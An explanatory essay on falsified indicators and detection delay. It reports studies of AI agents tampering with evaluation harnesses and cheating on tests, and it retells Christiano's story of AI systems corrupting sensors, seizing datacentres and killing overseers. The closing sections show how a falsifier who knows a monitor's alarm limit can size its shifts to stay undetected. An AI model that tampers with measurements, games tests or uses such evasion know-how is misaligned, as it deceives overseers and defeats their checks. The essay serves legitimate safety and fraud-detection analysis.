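# Detection Delay and the Speed of AI-Driven Decisions When Public Indicators Are Falsified

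## Falsified indicators, cross-checks and the objection from delay

An indicator is a published or recorded measure that people or machines use to judge how some part of society is doing. Examples include the inflation rate, a government's deficit, harvest yields, a company's accounts and a railway's accident record. Hardly anyone who relies on an indicator can check it in person. A central bank sets interest rates using a price index that others compiled, and a lender reads a balance sheet without counting the stock in the warehouse.

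Tampering means making an indicator look good, or falsifying it in some other way, without producing the outcome it stands for. A ministry can report grain that nobody harvested, and a company can book sales to customers who do not exist. The practice is much older than computers, but AI safety researchers began studying it because developers often train AI systems by rewarding measured results, and changing the measurement is sometimes easier than doing the work.

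A common reply is that large-scale tampering cannot succeed, because too many people keep too many records and the records would stop agreeing. People who raise the objection from delay can accept most of this, but they ask how long the disagreement would take to be noticed and what would happen in the meantime.

### Why redundancy should expose tampering

Suppose a ministry overstates the wheat harvest by a fifth. Mills still grind only the wheat that arrives, railways bill only for the wagons they filled, bread prices rise, and satellite images show thin fields. A consistency check compares sources like these, which should agree, to find out whether someone has corrupted one of them. Ten sources give 45 pairs to compare. To pass every check, the ministry must alter all the sources by amounts that fit together, season after season, including any sources it has yet to discover.

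In 2023, Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory, described an AI system that has to keep a diamond in a vault watched by two cameras. If the system hacks only one camera, the two pictures contradict each other. If it hacks both but the fake footage looks fake, the tampering is also visible. If it honestly tries to protect the diamond but a thief takes it, both cameras show an empty vault. Failed tampering therefore tends to produce conflicting readings, which an investigator can look for, while failure at the real task tends to produce readings that are all bad. Redwood acknowledged that a completely successful hack leaves no trace, and that some kinds of tampering might leave none even when they fail.

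The argument has strong intuitive appeal at the scale of a society. *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* calls it "kind of insane" to imagine a human rebellion today that succeeded and left no trace. The paper comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of sensor tampering. An essay on the Alignment Science Blog of the AI company Anthropic bases a whole strategy on the similar hope that, with many largely independent lines of defence, developers who fail to align a system can still catch the fault and fix it.

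Cross-checking depends heavily on the indicators being independent. A shared error is a fault that moves several indicators or checkers in the same direction, so that comparing them does not reveal it. ARC gives an example from number theory. One test of whether a number *n* is prime takes a smaller number *a*, raises it to the power *n*, and divides the result by *n*; if the remainder is *a*, the number passes. Primes always pass. Most other numbers fail for some choice of *a*, so a few repetitions look like good evidence. But 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, passes for every *a*, because 2, 10 and 16 (each factor less one) all divide 560. Running the test with five hundred different values of *a* would give five hundred passes and the wrong conclusion that 561 is prime. Catching the error requires a better test, and such tests exist.

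Hidden sensors may not solve the problem either. ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* considers installing a second set of sensors and leaving them out of the AI system's training task. The system might still discover these sensors, or infer their locations from the overseers' past habits, and falsify their readings too. ARC claims only that this could happen and does not estimate how likely it is.

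### Redwood's experiments and what followed

Redwood's *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned the idea into a test with four datasets, in which each item pairs a text with several yes-or-no measurements of whether some outcome occurred. In one dataset, the texts are short Python programs in which a vault starts with a diamond in it and a protector and a robber each act on the vault. Three measurements then record the vault's greatest shine, its greatest hardness and whether its printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one tampered item, the robber takes the diamond and leaves a rock that is just as hard, and the protector has rewritten the other two measurements to give the expected answers, so all three readings are positive even though the diamond is gone. Another dataset consists of stories about an AI system with a profit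 target, and in some of them the system plans to forge a bank's website to satisfy the auditor.

The researchers split each dataset into a trusted part, where they could rule out tampering, and an untrusted part, where it sometimes occurred. They tried to turn a language model that could predict the measurements into a tampering detector without showing it the truth about the untrusted part. They scored the detector by the probability that it ranks a random genuine success above a random fake one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector would score 1.

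The method that did best on most datasets drew on the two-camera idea. It learned to tell trusted items from items whose measurements contradicted each other, in the hope that it would also recognise tampering that left no contradiction. It beat the simple baselines on three of the four datasets. The baselines did better on the fourth, where the task is to judge whether a program that passes its tests is correct. No method was reliable on all four.

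A later paper, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), reached 0.98 or better on the same kind of score for language models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker has planted. The result is strong, but a planted backdoor is a different detection target from a falsified measurement.

More significantly, researchers no longer have to invent the tampering. Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, studied AI agents that repeatedly rewrite the code around a language model and keep the versions that score well. In their illustration, two altered lines of code replace the measured accuracy with a perfect 1.0 before the program saves it. They ran an AI auditor over public records from five such systems, and it reported tampering in between 18% and 85% of iterations, depending on the system. They counted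 unauthorised access and missing records as tampering, as well as false scores. The auditor was right about 90% of the time on seeded test cases, so some of these findings are probably false alarms caused by honest error or chance, and it will also have missed some real cases.

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine agents hard assignments with planted opportunities to cheat, and overall cheating rates ranged from 11% to 78%. In most of the counted cases, the agent read an answer it should have left alone. This inflates a result without falsifying a record, so it is only indirect evidence about tampering. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), similarly reports that every model tested for this attempted to cheat, and that when questioned afterwards the models described the act as wrong less than half the time. AISI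 adds that its staff review transcripts by hand and that, to the best of its knowledge, its published results contain no successful cheating. This supports cross-checking, at least where an expert institute has the time to do it.

### Christiano's 2021 story

"Another (outer) alignment failure story", a piece of informal fiction Christiano wrote in 2021, describes how cross-checks could work for years and then fail. The word "outer" refers to the story's assumption that each AI system actually pursues what its training rewarded, namely results that people will judge to be good in hindsight.

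The story opens in a boom, with AI systems running factories, investing money and helping the military decide which drones to buy. People can no longer assess a factory design or an investment argument on its merits, so they judge them by results, and some early frauds follow. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report an excellent quarter despite having no revenue. In a war game, the defending drones let the enemy take a city as long as they can corrupt the communications and make everything look fine.

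Problems caused by falsified indicators are easy to fix. Developers apply a large penalty in training when a fraud comes to light. They use corrected figures once an audit proves wrong, and they check on a city by satellite as well as by radio. The systems learn to treat early indicators as a rough signal of the real target, which includes nothing looking suspicious the following year.

People then add more sensors and audit the auditors. If someone corrupts the link to one camera, a hundred others can record the tampering. Up to this point, redundancy works as its defenders expect.

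Meanwhile, human understanding falls behind. The factories mostly make parts for other factories, and machines build and maintain the sensors. People could still shut everything down, but no country could do so alone without becoming militarily irrelevant. The AI auditors stop being useful because some never find a problem, while others, trained to be more sceptical, always find one but cannot demonstrate it in terms a human would follow, and the public grows numb to both.

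Finally the machinery for detecting problems breaks down, and no report shows it. Machines insert vulnerabilities into some sensors and destroy others too quickly for anyone to notice. They seize datacentres, replace the records with good news, and stop or kill the people who would intervene. Christiano attributes this partly to speed. Sensors improve only when people think of new ways to look, which has always been slow and by the end is hopelessly slow compared with the automated world.

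A reader asked why no AI system inspecting the scheme would expose it to earn a reward. Christiano replied that developers would train systems to do so if people could follow the demonstration. The story therefore depends on there being plans whose harm people cannot see even after someone has pointed out every hidden problem. Anyone who doubts that such plans exist has good reason to doubt the ending.

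Christiano did not offer the story as a forecast. It assumes that alignment is somewhat harder than he expected, that society is more competent and that the outcome is worse. He placed it at "maybe" the 10th to 20th percentile on each, and did not combine these into a probability for the plot. In the story, about three years pass between a slightly strange world and runaway technological growth, while his own guess was three to thirty. He thought a much slower transition would make the story significantly less scary, mostly because people would have time to solve the problems. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he separately estimated that failure to align AI makes the future perhaps 10% or 20% worse in expectation, but that figure covers alignment failure in general.

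Fiction can't show how often such frauds happen, but it can show why a long run of caught frauds may be weak reassurance. Penalties for discovered tampering favour honest systems, but they equally favour systems whose tampering nobody discovers. ARC also warns that if developers keep hardening their measurements, they may end up with systems that "work well for a long time" and then fail abruptly.

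### The objection from delay

The argument from timing needs far less than seized datacentres. It has three premises.

1. Checks take time. The detection lag runs from the first false figure to evidence that convinces those who could act on it. The response lag runs from that evidence to the halting or reversal of decisions that rested on the figure.
2. Decisions take effect within that time. How many do so depends on the decision tempo, the number of consequential decisions that people or machines take per unit of time.
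3. Nobody can undo some of those effects at a bearable cost. The time to lock-in runs from the first false figure to the point after which this is so. Lock-in itself is a state in which an outcome persists even though people know it rests on an error and want to change it.

It follows that exposure may come too late, even if it is certain to come.

The premise that checks take time is the hardest of the three to deny. When two sources disagree, an analyst can see that something is wrong but not what. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) addresses this problem, in which an analyst who sees an odd data point cannot immediately tell whether the measurement is faulty or the process behind it has really changed. AISI says that checking for cheating slows down its evaluations, and that rapid deployment may pressure evaluators to move faster than proper checking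 allows.

There is also some small-scale evidence on the second premise. Wang and colleagues found that tampered edits often persisted in the lineage of the best-scoring agent, so later versions descended from them. The audit took place only after the runs ended. The runs show false figures feeding into later choices, but they provide little evidence about harm because they were research runs whose results affected nobody outside them.

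The third premise is probably the easiest to dispute. It is false by definition in the setting that Christiano calls *low stakes alignment*, because people can gather data and retrain the systems before anything irreversible happens. Much ordinary business may be like that. The conclusion is also only about what may happen, so it is compatible with most falsifications being discovered in time. How worrying it is depends on how long the lags are and how quickly the effects become irreversible.

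### Who does the falsifying

The same premises fit two quite different situations, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the other.

The AI systems that make the fast decisions may also falsify the figures. They would then control part of the evidence about their own decisions and could lengthen the detection lag. This would happen only if something had already gone wrong in training. Investigators would have one advantage, because the system may contain information about the tampering. ARC's 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* posed the problem of extracting such information. It starts from a model that predicts camera images and in some sense "knows" that someone has tampered with the camera, although the images do not show it. Redwood's detectors are meant to extract this kind of information.

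Alternatively, AI systems may act on figures that somebody else falsified. If a company invents its accounts, a lending model that works as its developers intended will lend on the basis of them, more quickly and in more places than a credit committee could. No AI is misaligned in this case, and the fraud may leave no trace inside the model, so searching its internals may turn up nothing. Old cases of human fraud are therefore far more relevant to this version of the objection than the cheating rates of AI agents, which hardly bear on it.

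The difference also affects which checks work. *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* argues that sensors withheld from an AI planner will probably catch tampering by the planner, since it gains nothing by spending resources on readings that do not affect its score. But an outside thief who wants to fool the human overseer has a reason to fake every reading the overseer might consult. So the version with well-behaved AI systems requires fewer assumptions about AI, but its falsifier may be more thorough.

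### Correcting a figure and correcting an outcome

When a statistical office learns that the harvest was a fifth smaller than reported, it can correct the number, but the country does not get back the wheat it exported because of the old one. In a smaller example from Christiano's story, people with bad AI advisers lost a lot of money even though regulators eventually shut down the Ponzi fund. The penalty in training changes how later systems behave but does not help the first investors.

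The argument from redundancy gives reasons to expect that false figures will be discovered. It is compatible with the objection from delay, which concerns the outcomes of decisions based on those figures. A late correction stops further decisions from resting on the error, but how much of the earlier damage it can repair varies widely. A pension office that used too low an inflation rate can pay the arrears with interest. A farmer who slaughtered a breeding herd because of a false feed forecast needs years to build up another, however quickly the forecaster publishes the right number.

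## Where the time goes between a false figure and a correction

Suppose again that a ministry reports a wheat harvest a fifth larger than the real one, and people export grain because of that figure. Six things normally have to happen before they stop.

1. Publication: the ministry releases the figure, some weeks or months after the harvest it describes.
2. Comparison: someone sets the figure beside a source that ought to agree with it, such as the mills' intake, and finds a gap.
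3. Attribution: someone works out whether the gap comes from tampering or from honest error.
4. Public acceptance: the people who could act on the finding come to believe it, along with enough of the others whose cooperation they need.
5. Decision: one of those people resolves to do something, for example to suspend exports.
6. Execution: ports, banks or courts carry the decision out.

The first four steps make up the detection lag and the last two the response lag. Real cases don't always follow this order. Investors may sell before attribution, and a case can return from attribution to comparison when the falsifier offers an innocent explanation. The list still helps identify which steps take months, which depends a good deal on who is checking.

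### Statisticians and their calendars

Statistical offices publish early estimates from incomplete data and revise them later. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis normally gives a first estimate of quarterly GDP, the value of everything the economy produces, about a month after the quarter ends. Two fuller estimates follow at monthly intervals, and each September the bureau revises the figures for earlier years. The US consumer price index for one month appears around the middle of the next, and statisticians normally don't revise the unadjusted index after that. A falsified GDP figure would therefore be compared with better data several times, on published dates, but a falsified price index might stand until an outsider challenged it.

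Employment figures show most clearly how long the wait is. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates the number of US jobs every month from a survey of about 119,000 businesses and government agencies, according to the American Action Forum's *Revisions Published With (Thankfully) Little Fanfare*. Once a year it adjusts the estimate to match a nearly complete count from the tax records employers file for unemployment insurance. This count is better than the survey but takes longer to arrive. On 27 August 2026, the survey ran to July but the tax-record count only to the previous December, according to Berger's *The Preliminary Benchmark Revision Estimate* (2026).

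The Bureau of Labor Statistics published its survey figure for March 2025 in early April 2025. On 9 September, *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2025) estimated that the figure was 911,000 jobs too high. *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026) put the final correction at 862,000 jobs, or 0.5%. Revisions over the previous ten years had averaged 0.2% in either direction and never exceeded 0.3%. The warning came five months after the original figure was published, and the final correction came after ten. Because the bureau spreads each correction over the preceding year, the figure for April 2024, first published that May, received its share of the correction about 21 months later.

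The bureau describes such revisions as a standard part of its method, but honest errors this large would make falsification hard to detect. The United States has roughly 160 million payroll jobs, so the average revision of 0.2% is about 320,000 jobs. Anyone who added 300,000 fake jobs to the survey total, at 25,000 a month for a year, would create a gap of ordinary size. In a year like 2025, the fake jobs would make a bad revision about a third larger, and analysts would look for the cause in the sampling. Analysts also cannot reliably predict the size or direction of an honest revision. The day before the next preliminary estimate came out, Berger thought an upward revision more likely than a downward one, but the estimate was a reduction of 79,000.

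A great strength of the annual comparison is that it corrects the number without anyone having to establish who or what caused the gap, because the bureau moves its estimate to the level in the tax records regardless. That protects the published total as long as the falsifier can't also tamper with the tax records. It doesn't stop the person responsible from doing the same again next year.

Attribution can also go wrong in the opposite direction, when people treat a routine correction as a scandal. The Washington Examiner's *Payroll job count to be revised down by 911,000, BLS says* reported that President Trump was already attacking the bureau over its downward revisions when the 911,000 figure came out. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, responded in *Today's BLS preliminary benchmark revisions are necessary for timely and accurate data* that the tax records are more accurate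 than the survey but arrive later, so an agency has to revise its figures if it wants to be both prompt and right. People who have heard routine corrections denounced as scandals will probably find it harder to recognise a real warning about falsified statistics.

### How long company frauds last

*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, as reported by members who investigated them. The median fraud lasted 12 months before it was detected. For financial statement fraud, the kind closest to a falsified indicator, the median was 24 months. A third of all cases were detected within six months, while 5% ran for more than five years.

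Frauds by ordinary employees lasted a median of 8 months and those by owners and executives 23, perhaps because executives can overrule the people who would normally check them. Frauds found by automated monitoring of transactions or data had lasted a median of 7 months, against 12 for those uncovered through a tip and 18 for those found by an external auditor. Monitoring software may be good at catching the kinds of fraud that leave a trail in transaction data, so the comparison does not show that it would have caught the longer frauds sooner. Tips remain by far the most common means of discovery, at 43% of cases, and more than half of them come from employees, which means that employee tips exposed roughly a quarter of all frauds.

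All these durations come from frauds that someone caught. ACFE cautions that its cases do not cover all fraud, and the missing part may be larger. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimated its size using the collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen, which followed the scandal at its client Enron in late 2001. Andersen's other clients, about a fifth of large listed US companies, had to find new auditors, and journalists, short sellers and the companies' own directors all had reason to examine their books.

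Suppose that the same share *f* of Andersen's clients and of other companies was committing fraud before the collapse. Let *q* be the chance that a fraud surfaces under normal scrutiny and *r* the chance under the scrutiny that Andersen's former clients faced. The observed fraud rates are then *qf* among other companies and *rf* among Andersen's former clients. Dividing the first rate by the second removes the unknown *f* and leaves *q*/*r*. Since *r* cannot be more than 1, *q* cannot be more than this ratio, so the ratio is an upper limit on the chance that a fraud comes to light in normal times.

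The estimated share of frauds that are detected ranged from 0.29 to 0.52, depending on how Dyck and colleagues defined fraud. Their best estimate was 0.33, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 0.45, so at least about two frauds in three escape detection. The weak point is the assumption that Andersen's clients were no more fraudulent than other companies. They defend it with earlier studies that found no difference in the quality of Andersen's audits, and with their own comparison of the two groups of companies before Andersen collapsed.

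Their estimate covers whether a fraud surfaces, not how soon. It is also based on large American companies about 25 years ago, whereas ACFE's cases include a lot of petty theft, so the two sets of figures can't simply be multiplied together. But if close to two-thirds of accounting frauds go undetected, the typical fraud is never caught, and the 24-month median describes only the minority that are.

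Even when a fraud surfaces, legal attribution is often never completed. Dyck and colleagues call the frauds they study "alleged" because fraud requires proof of intent, which only a court can establish, and all their cases settled first. Executives have a strong motive to settle because their liability insurance does not protect them if a court convicts them. In other cases, the organisation never refers the fraud to law enforcement. ACFE members reported that 54% of cases were referred, and that 72% of those referrals ended in a conviction. Among organisations that made no referral, about half said that internal discipline was enough and about a third feared bad publicity.

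### Wirecard, 2015 to 2027

Wirecard was a payments company near Munich that joined the DAX, Germany's leading index of 30 shares. In June 2020 it announced that €1.9 billion of its cash was missing. Two accounts give dates for most of the steps. *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020), by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), examines how the German supervisors behaved. *Wirecard* (McCrum, 2020) sets out the chronology for the *Financial Times*, which did most to expose the company and which Wirecard sued in March 2019, according to Euronews (2022).

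| Step | What happened | When |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Wirecard issues the accounts for 2015 to 2018, which prosecutors later call false | 2016 to April 2019 |
| Comparison | The *Financial Times* finds inconsistencies in earlier accounts, then a mismatch between the price of an Indian acquisition and Indian company filings | April to November 2015 |
| Attribution | Short sellers allege fraud; the *Financial Times* reports forged contracts; two Philippine banks disown Wirecard's documents | February 2016; January 2019; 16 June 2020 |
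| Public acceptance | Wirecard concedes that the €1.9 billion probably does not exist | 22 June 2020 |
| Decision | Police arrest the former chief executive, Markus Braun; the company files for insolvency | 23 and 25 June 2020 |
| Execution | Examiners declare the 2018 accounts erroneous; prosecutors bring charges; a court is due to give its verdict | 6 July 2020; March 2022; 14 January 2027 |

The comparison came first, before the company had issued the earliest of the accounts in the charges. Those accounts cover 2015 to 2018, according to PYMNTS's *Wirecard Ex-Boss Markus Braun Charged with Fraud by German Prosecutors*. If the 2015 accounts were the first false ones, the detection lag was a little over four years. The lag was longer if the journalists' first doubts were already justified. The head of a shareholder association had alleged irregularities in the balance sheet in 2008.

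Nearly all of that time was spent on attribution. In Germany, the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP) examined company accounts first, and BaFin, the financial regulator, could take over if it had substantial doubts about the examination. FREP selected Wirecard's 2014 accounts in December 2014, by routine rotation, and closed the examination two years later, having found no sign of error. In the meantime, BaFin had forwarded a critical article from *Der Spiegel*, and a whistle-blower had written to FREP about money that Wirecard supposedly owed and was owed in its card business. ESMA later judged that FREP should have followed up these allegations more thoroughly and sceptically, but acknowledged that hindsight easily distorts such a judgement.

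Wirecard also had an explanation for every accusation, and some were plausible. It blamed short sellers, investors who sell borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. Some of its critics did stand to gain from a fall in the share price, and after the 2008 attack the German authorities had prosecuted two men who had not disclosed their positions. When the *Financial Times* reported on suspect contracts in Singapore in January 2019, a law firm working for Wirecard was already investigating them. In March Wirecard announced that the investigation was finished, and it admitted to errors worth €1.5 million in 2017, about a thousandth of that year's revenue. Admitting small errors can make a discrepancy look explained. McCrum recounts that reporters who tried to visit some of Wirecard's business partners in the Philippines found a retired seaman and his family living at the address,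 but this did not show that any particular bank balance was false.

In October 2019 Wirecard appointed the accounting firm KPMG to settle the matter. After six months, KPMG reported that it could not verify the arrangements behind most of the profits from 2016 to 2018. This was a bad result for the company but not a finding of fraud, and Wirecard told investors that KPMG had found nothing incriminating. The case was finally decided by the much simpler question of whether papers listing €1.9 billion at two Philippine banks were genuine. The company's regular auditor, EY, received the papers in March 2020, and on 16 June the banks told EY that they were "spurious".

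Wirecard's lenders could then call in €2 billion of loans, and the company filed for insolvency on 25 June, nine days after the banks' answer. By then investors had been acting on the false figures for years. Pension funds that track the DAX had bought the shares automatically from September 2018. The Japanese conglomerate SoftBank arranged to invest €900 million in April 2019, and that September Wirecard sold €500 million of bonds that Moody's had rated investment grade. According to the Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess in München*, about 50,000 shareholders will probably get nothing back.

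BaFin asked FREP on 15 February 2019 to examine Wirecard's accounts for the first half of 2018. FREP finished on 6 July 2020, almost 17 months later and two weeks after Wirecard had conceded the main point. The criminal case has taken longer. The trial opened in December 2022 and has run for more than 300 hearing days, and the judges plan to give their verdict on 14 January 2027, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard* (2026). People had hoped for a verdict before Christmas, but two defence lawyers had conflicting schedules, according to *Wirecard-Urteil wahrscheinlich erst 2027*. Braun maintains that his fellow executive Jan Marsalek, who is still on the run, deceived him. The judges called that defence baseless in September 2026, the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess* reported, but until they rule, his responsibility for the false accounts remains an allegation.

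### Why prices can move years before officials do

Wirecard's shares peaked at €191 in August 2018 and had fallen below €100 by February 2019, sixteen months before anyone proved that the cash was missing. Investors can sell on suspicion alone. Suppose a share is worth *H* if the accounts are honest and nothing if they are false, and investors put the chance of fraud at *p*. A fair price is then (1 − *p*) × *H*. If *H* is €191 and the price is €100, *p* is about 48%. This estimate is crude because it attributes the whole fall to suspicion of fraud, but it shows how a market can respond to doubt by degrees, as each investor trades on a private guess without having to persuade anyone else.

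Prices are not a fully independent check on the accounts, though. In 2017, after EY gave Wirecard a clean audit and the company reported better cash flow, the shares more than doubled. Investors who start from audited figures inherit whatever is wrong with them. A falling price also does not show which figure is false, or whether any figure is. BaFin treated the fall in Wirecard's share price in early 2019 as a danger in itself. It opened an inquiry into market manipulation two days after the *Financial Times* published its report of forged contracts, and on 18 February it banned short selling in the company's shares for two months, with a favourable opinion from ESMA. In April it filed a criminal complaint against market participants and two journalists.

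BaFin could act quickly when it thought it knew who was at fault. Its slowness over the accounts had more to do with rules about who could or had to act. BaFin needed substantial doubts about FREP's work before it could take over, but it never got enough detail from FREP to judge that work properly. Both bodies had to alert prosecutors if they suspected a crime, but they believed this required strong evidence, and ESMA concluded that they may have lacked the powers to demand the information that would supply it. Confidentiality rules also made it harder for them to share what they knew. In late October 2019 FREP decided to wait for KPMG's report, and on 7 and 14 May 2020, after KPMG had reported, BaFin still found no substantial doubts about how FREP was proceeding.

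ESMA judged that both bodies had enough staff on the case and that they were highly skilled, so none of this came from a shortage of people. Thousands of investors had a reason to sell when the share price fell to half its peak, but the fall did not oblige any particular official to act, and a steeper one would not have either.

### Which of the steps machines could shorten

Publication and comparison depend mostly on data. Faster computers would do little to speed up corrections to the US payroll figures, because matching the survey to tax records is easy once the records exist. The months are spent waiting for employers to file and for state agencies to process the returns. If employers reported each payday's wages as they paid them, the ten-month wait could shrink to weeks. For company accounts, much of the material for a comparison is already public but goes unread. The *Financial Times*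 found the Indian mismatch in filings that anyone could have consulted. AI systems could plausibly run that kind of search for every subsidiary of every listed company, but they would also find many innocent discrepancies that someone would have to explain.

Attribution depends partly on data and partly on human judgement, and at Wirecard it also depended on permission. Reading more documents would not have shown that the Philippine bank accounts were empty, because the banks held the evidence and banks restrict who can see a customer's balance. If an auditor has a direct and lawful connection to the bank, a computer can confirm a balance in seconds. That connection might have saved more time than a much better analysis of the published accounts. Software is less help in deciding whether a false entry was deliberate, since that usually depends on what particular people knew, and they have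 strong reasons to lie about it.

Public acceptance depends almost entirely on judgement, and a machine's findings may not speed it up much. Sceptics had made most of the case against Wirecard by the autumn of 2019, but investors and officials lacked a source that they all trusted and that had no stake in the share price. An AI auditor would have to earn that trust, presumably through a record of correct findings, and would lose it quickly if it raised as many false alarms as honest statistical errors could trigger.

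The decision to act involves both judgement and law, but people can make part of it in advance, as Wirecard's banks had done. Their right to call in the loans depended on whether the company produced audited accounts, so they didn't have to prove fraud or wait for anyone else to prove it. A computer could apply such a condition as soon as a deadline passed.

Execution also has some steps that can be immediate and others that need time. A payment system can freeze an account at once, but a court has to hear the accused, and some of that delay protects people who turn out to be innocent. In April 2019 BaFin filed a criminal complaint against Wirecard's critics. German procedure gave prosecutors time to look into the complaint before anyone was punished, and fourteen months later the same prosecutors' office was investigating Wirecard's board.

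## How long a careful falsifier can stay undetected

Two Philippine banks exposed Wirecard by answering one question about €1.9 billion. If a falsifier keeps every false figure within the range of honest error, no single question can expose the falsification. Investigators have to gather evidence from many small discrepancies, and statisticians can calculate how long that takes.

In the theory of sequential change detection, a monitor, which may be a person or a program, receives observations one at a time and tries to raise an alarm soon after something changes without raising too many false alarms. An alarm is only a reason to look more closely. It completes the comparison step of a correction, and people then spend months on attribution and the steps after it.

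### Adding up small discrepancies

Suppose the wheat ministry now attempts a smaller falsification. Each month it reports how much wheat farmers delivered, and the mills report how much they received. The two figures never match exactly, because some lorries are on the road at the end of the month, clerks make mistakes, and honest revisions later change both numbers. If the gap between them has a standard deviation of 10,000 tonnes, it falls within 10,000 tonnes of its usual level in about two months out of three. We can call 10,000 tonnes one unit of noise.

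The simplest monitor, which quality engineers call a Shewhart chart, checks only the latest month and raises an alarm if the gap is too wide. If one false alarm every 120 months on average is acceptable, the limit has to be about 2.4 units. A ministry that adds 10,000 tonnes a month shifts the gap by one unit. Most of the falsified months stay under the limit, so the chart takes about a year on average to catch the ministry. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) attributes this weakness to the fact that the chart ignores all earlier observations.

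The CUSUM procedure, short for "cumulative sum", keeps them. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954, and it works like this:

1. The monitor picks the size of shift to look for, in units of noise.
2. Each month the monitor takes the gap, subtracts half that shift, and multiplies the result by the shift. This gives the month's score.
3. The monitor adds the score to a running total, and resets the total to zero if it has gone negative.
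4. When the total reaches a threshold *h*, the monitor raises an alarm.

Each month's score is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable that month's gap would be under falsification and under honest reporting. On average, honest months lower the total and falsified months raise it. Without the reset, ten years of honest reporting would push the total so low that someone could then falsify figures for years before the total climbed back.

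For a shift of one unit, the score is the gap minus 0.5. Suppose the threshold is 4 and the gaps over six months are 0.3, 1.6, 0.2, 1.9, 0.9 and 2.1 units. The running total is then 0, 1.1, 0.8, 2.2, 2.6 and 4.2, so the monitor raises an alarm in the sixth month, even though no single gap reached the Shewhart limit of 2.4.

A lower threshold gives quicker detection but more false alarms. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data in which the average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after the 500th observation, a change too small to see by eye. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detects the change 60 observations after it happens. With a threshold of 1, it would have detected the change much sooner, but it raises a false alarm at the 112th observation.

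A cleverer method cannot escape this trade-off. In 1971, Lorden proposed comparing monitors that keep false alarms below an agreed rate by their worst-case average delay. Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is the best possible monitor on that measure, assuming the statistical distributions of honest and falsified data are known. Under that assumption, even a very capable AI system could not beat CUSUM on the same data with the same limit on false alarms. To do better, it would need better data or a way to investigate alarms with fewer resources, so that it could handle more of them.

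### The delay for a given false-alarm limit

For data that arrive continuously, Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, use two exact formulas, in which μ is the shift in units of noise and e is about 2.718:

mean time to a false alarm = (2/μ²)(eʰ − h − 1)

mean delay = (2/μ²)(e⁻ʰ + h − 1)

The delay is measured from when the running total is zero, the worst case for the monitor. As *h* grows, the time to a false alarm grows exponentially, while the delay grows only roughly in proportion to *h*. The simulated delay of 60 observations with a threshold of 2 was lucky. For that threshold and a shift of 0.1, the formulas give an average delay from zero of about 230 observations.

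Suppose the monitor of the wheat figures allows at most one false alarm per 120 months. For a shift of one unit, 2/μ² is 2, so eʰ − h − 1 must equal 60, which gives a threshold of 4.18. The mean delay is then 2 × (0.015 + 3.18), or 6.4 months. The same calculation for smaller shifts gives the rest of the table. The last column is the cumulative distortion, which is the monthly shift times the delay.

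| Monthly shift, in units of noise | Wheat added each month | Threshold *h* | Mean delay | Cumulative distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 tonnes | 4.18 | 6.4 months | 6.4 units (64,000 tonnes) |
| 0.5 | 5,000 tonnes | 2.94 | 16 months | 8.0 units (80,000 tonnes) |
| 0.25 | 2,500 tonnes | 1.89 | 33 months | 8.4 units (84,000 tonnes) |
| 0.1 | 1,000 tonnes | 0.93 | 65 months | 6.5 units (65,000 tonnes) |

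With monthly data, the total jumps past the threshold instead of just touching it. A monitor would set the threshold somewhat lower to allow for this, and the delays would stay close to those in the table.

The falsifier gains by making the shift smaller, but only up to a point. Cutting the shift from 1 to 0.5 more than doubles the delay, so the total distortion goes up. Cutting it from 0.25 to 0.1 doesn't quite double the delay, so the total goes down. This happens because even an honest ministry would set off an alarm after 120 months on average. A falsifier can't expect to last longer than that, so a very small shift misreports less wheat over about the same time. The falsifier's best choice is a shift of about 0.3, which goes undetected for 28 months on average and adds up to 84,000 tonnes.

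The values in the last column vary little, so a falsifier doesn't need to find the exact optimum.

 Any shift between about 0.15 and 0.6 yields roughly nine-tenths of the maximum or more.

The alarm is also weaker evidence when the shift is small. When it sounds at a threshold of 4.18, the data since the apparent start of the shift are about 65 times as probable under falsification as under honest reporting. At a threshold of 0.93, they are only 2.5 times as probable, so investigators have very little evidence to present and the ministry can plausibly blame the lorries.

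### A falsifier who knows the alarm limit

Let γ be the average time between false alarms that the monitor requires, which is 120 months in the wheat example. The falsifier may well know γ, since agencies publish their methods and a company can learn what its auditors tolerate. Ramtin and colleagues analyse a falsifier who chooses the shift with γ in mind. For large γ, the most damaging shift is of order 1/√γ, and the total damage is of order √γ.

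The average of γ months of data has a standard error of 1/√γ units, so a shift of about that size is barely visible even when the monitor pools all the data recorded between two false alarms. The detection delay is then comparable to γ, and the total shift accumulated before detection is about γ times 1/√γ, or √γ. Such a falsifier is called covert, because the monitor takes about as long to detect a real change as to raise a false alarm. The monitor detects a much larger shift far sooner, while a much smaller one stays hidden but achieves little.

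The two formulas give the constants that "of order" leaves unspecified. The most damaging shift is about 3.3/√γ, the delay is about 0.23γ, and the cumulative distortion is about 0.77√γ. In the wheat example, where γ = 120, the shift is about 0.3 units, the delay about 28 months, and the cumulative distortion about 8.4 units.

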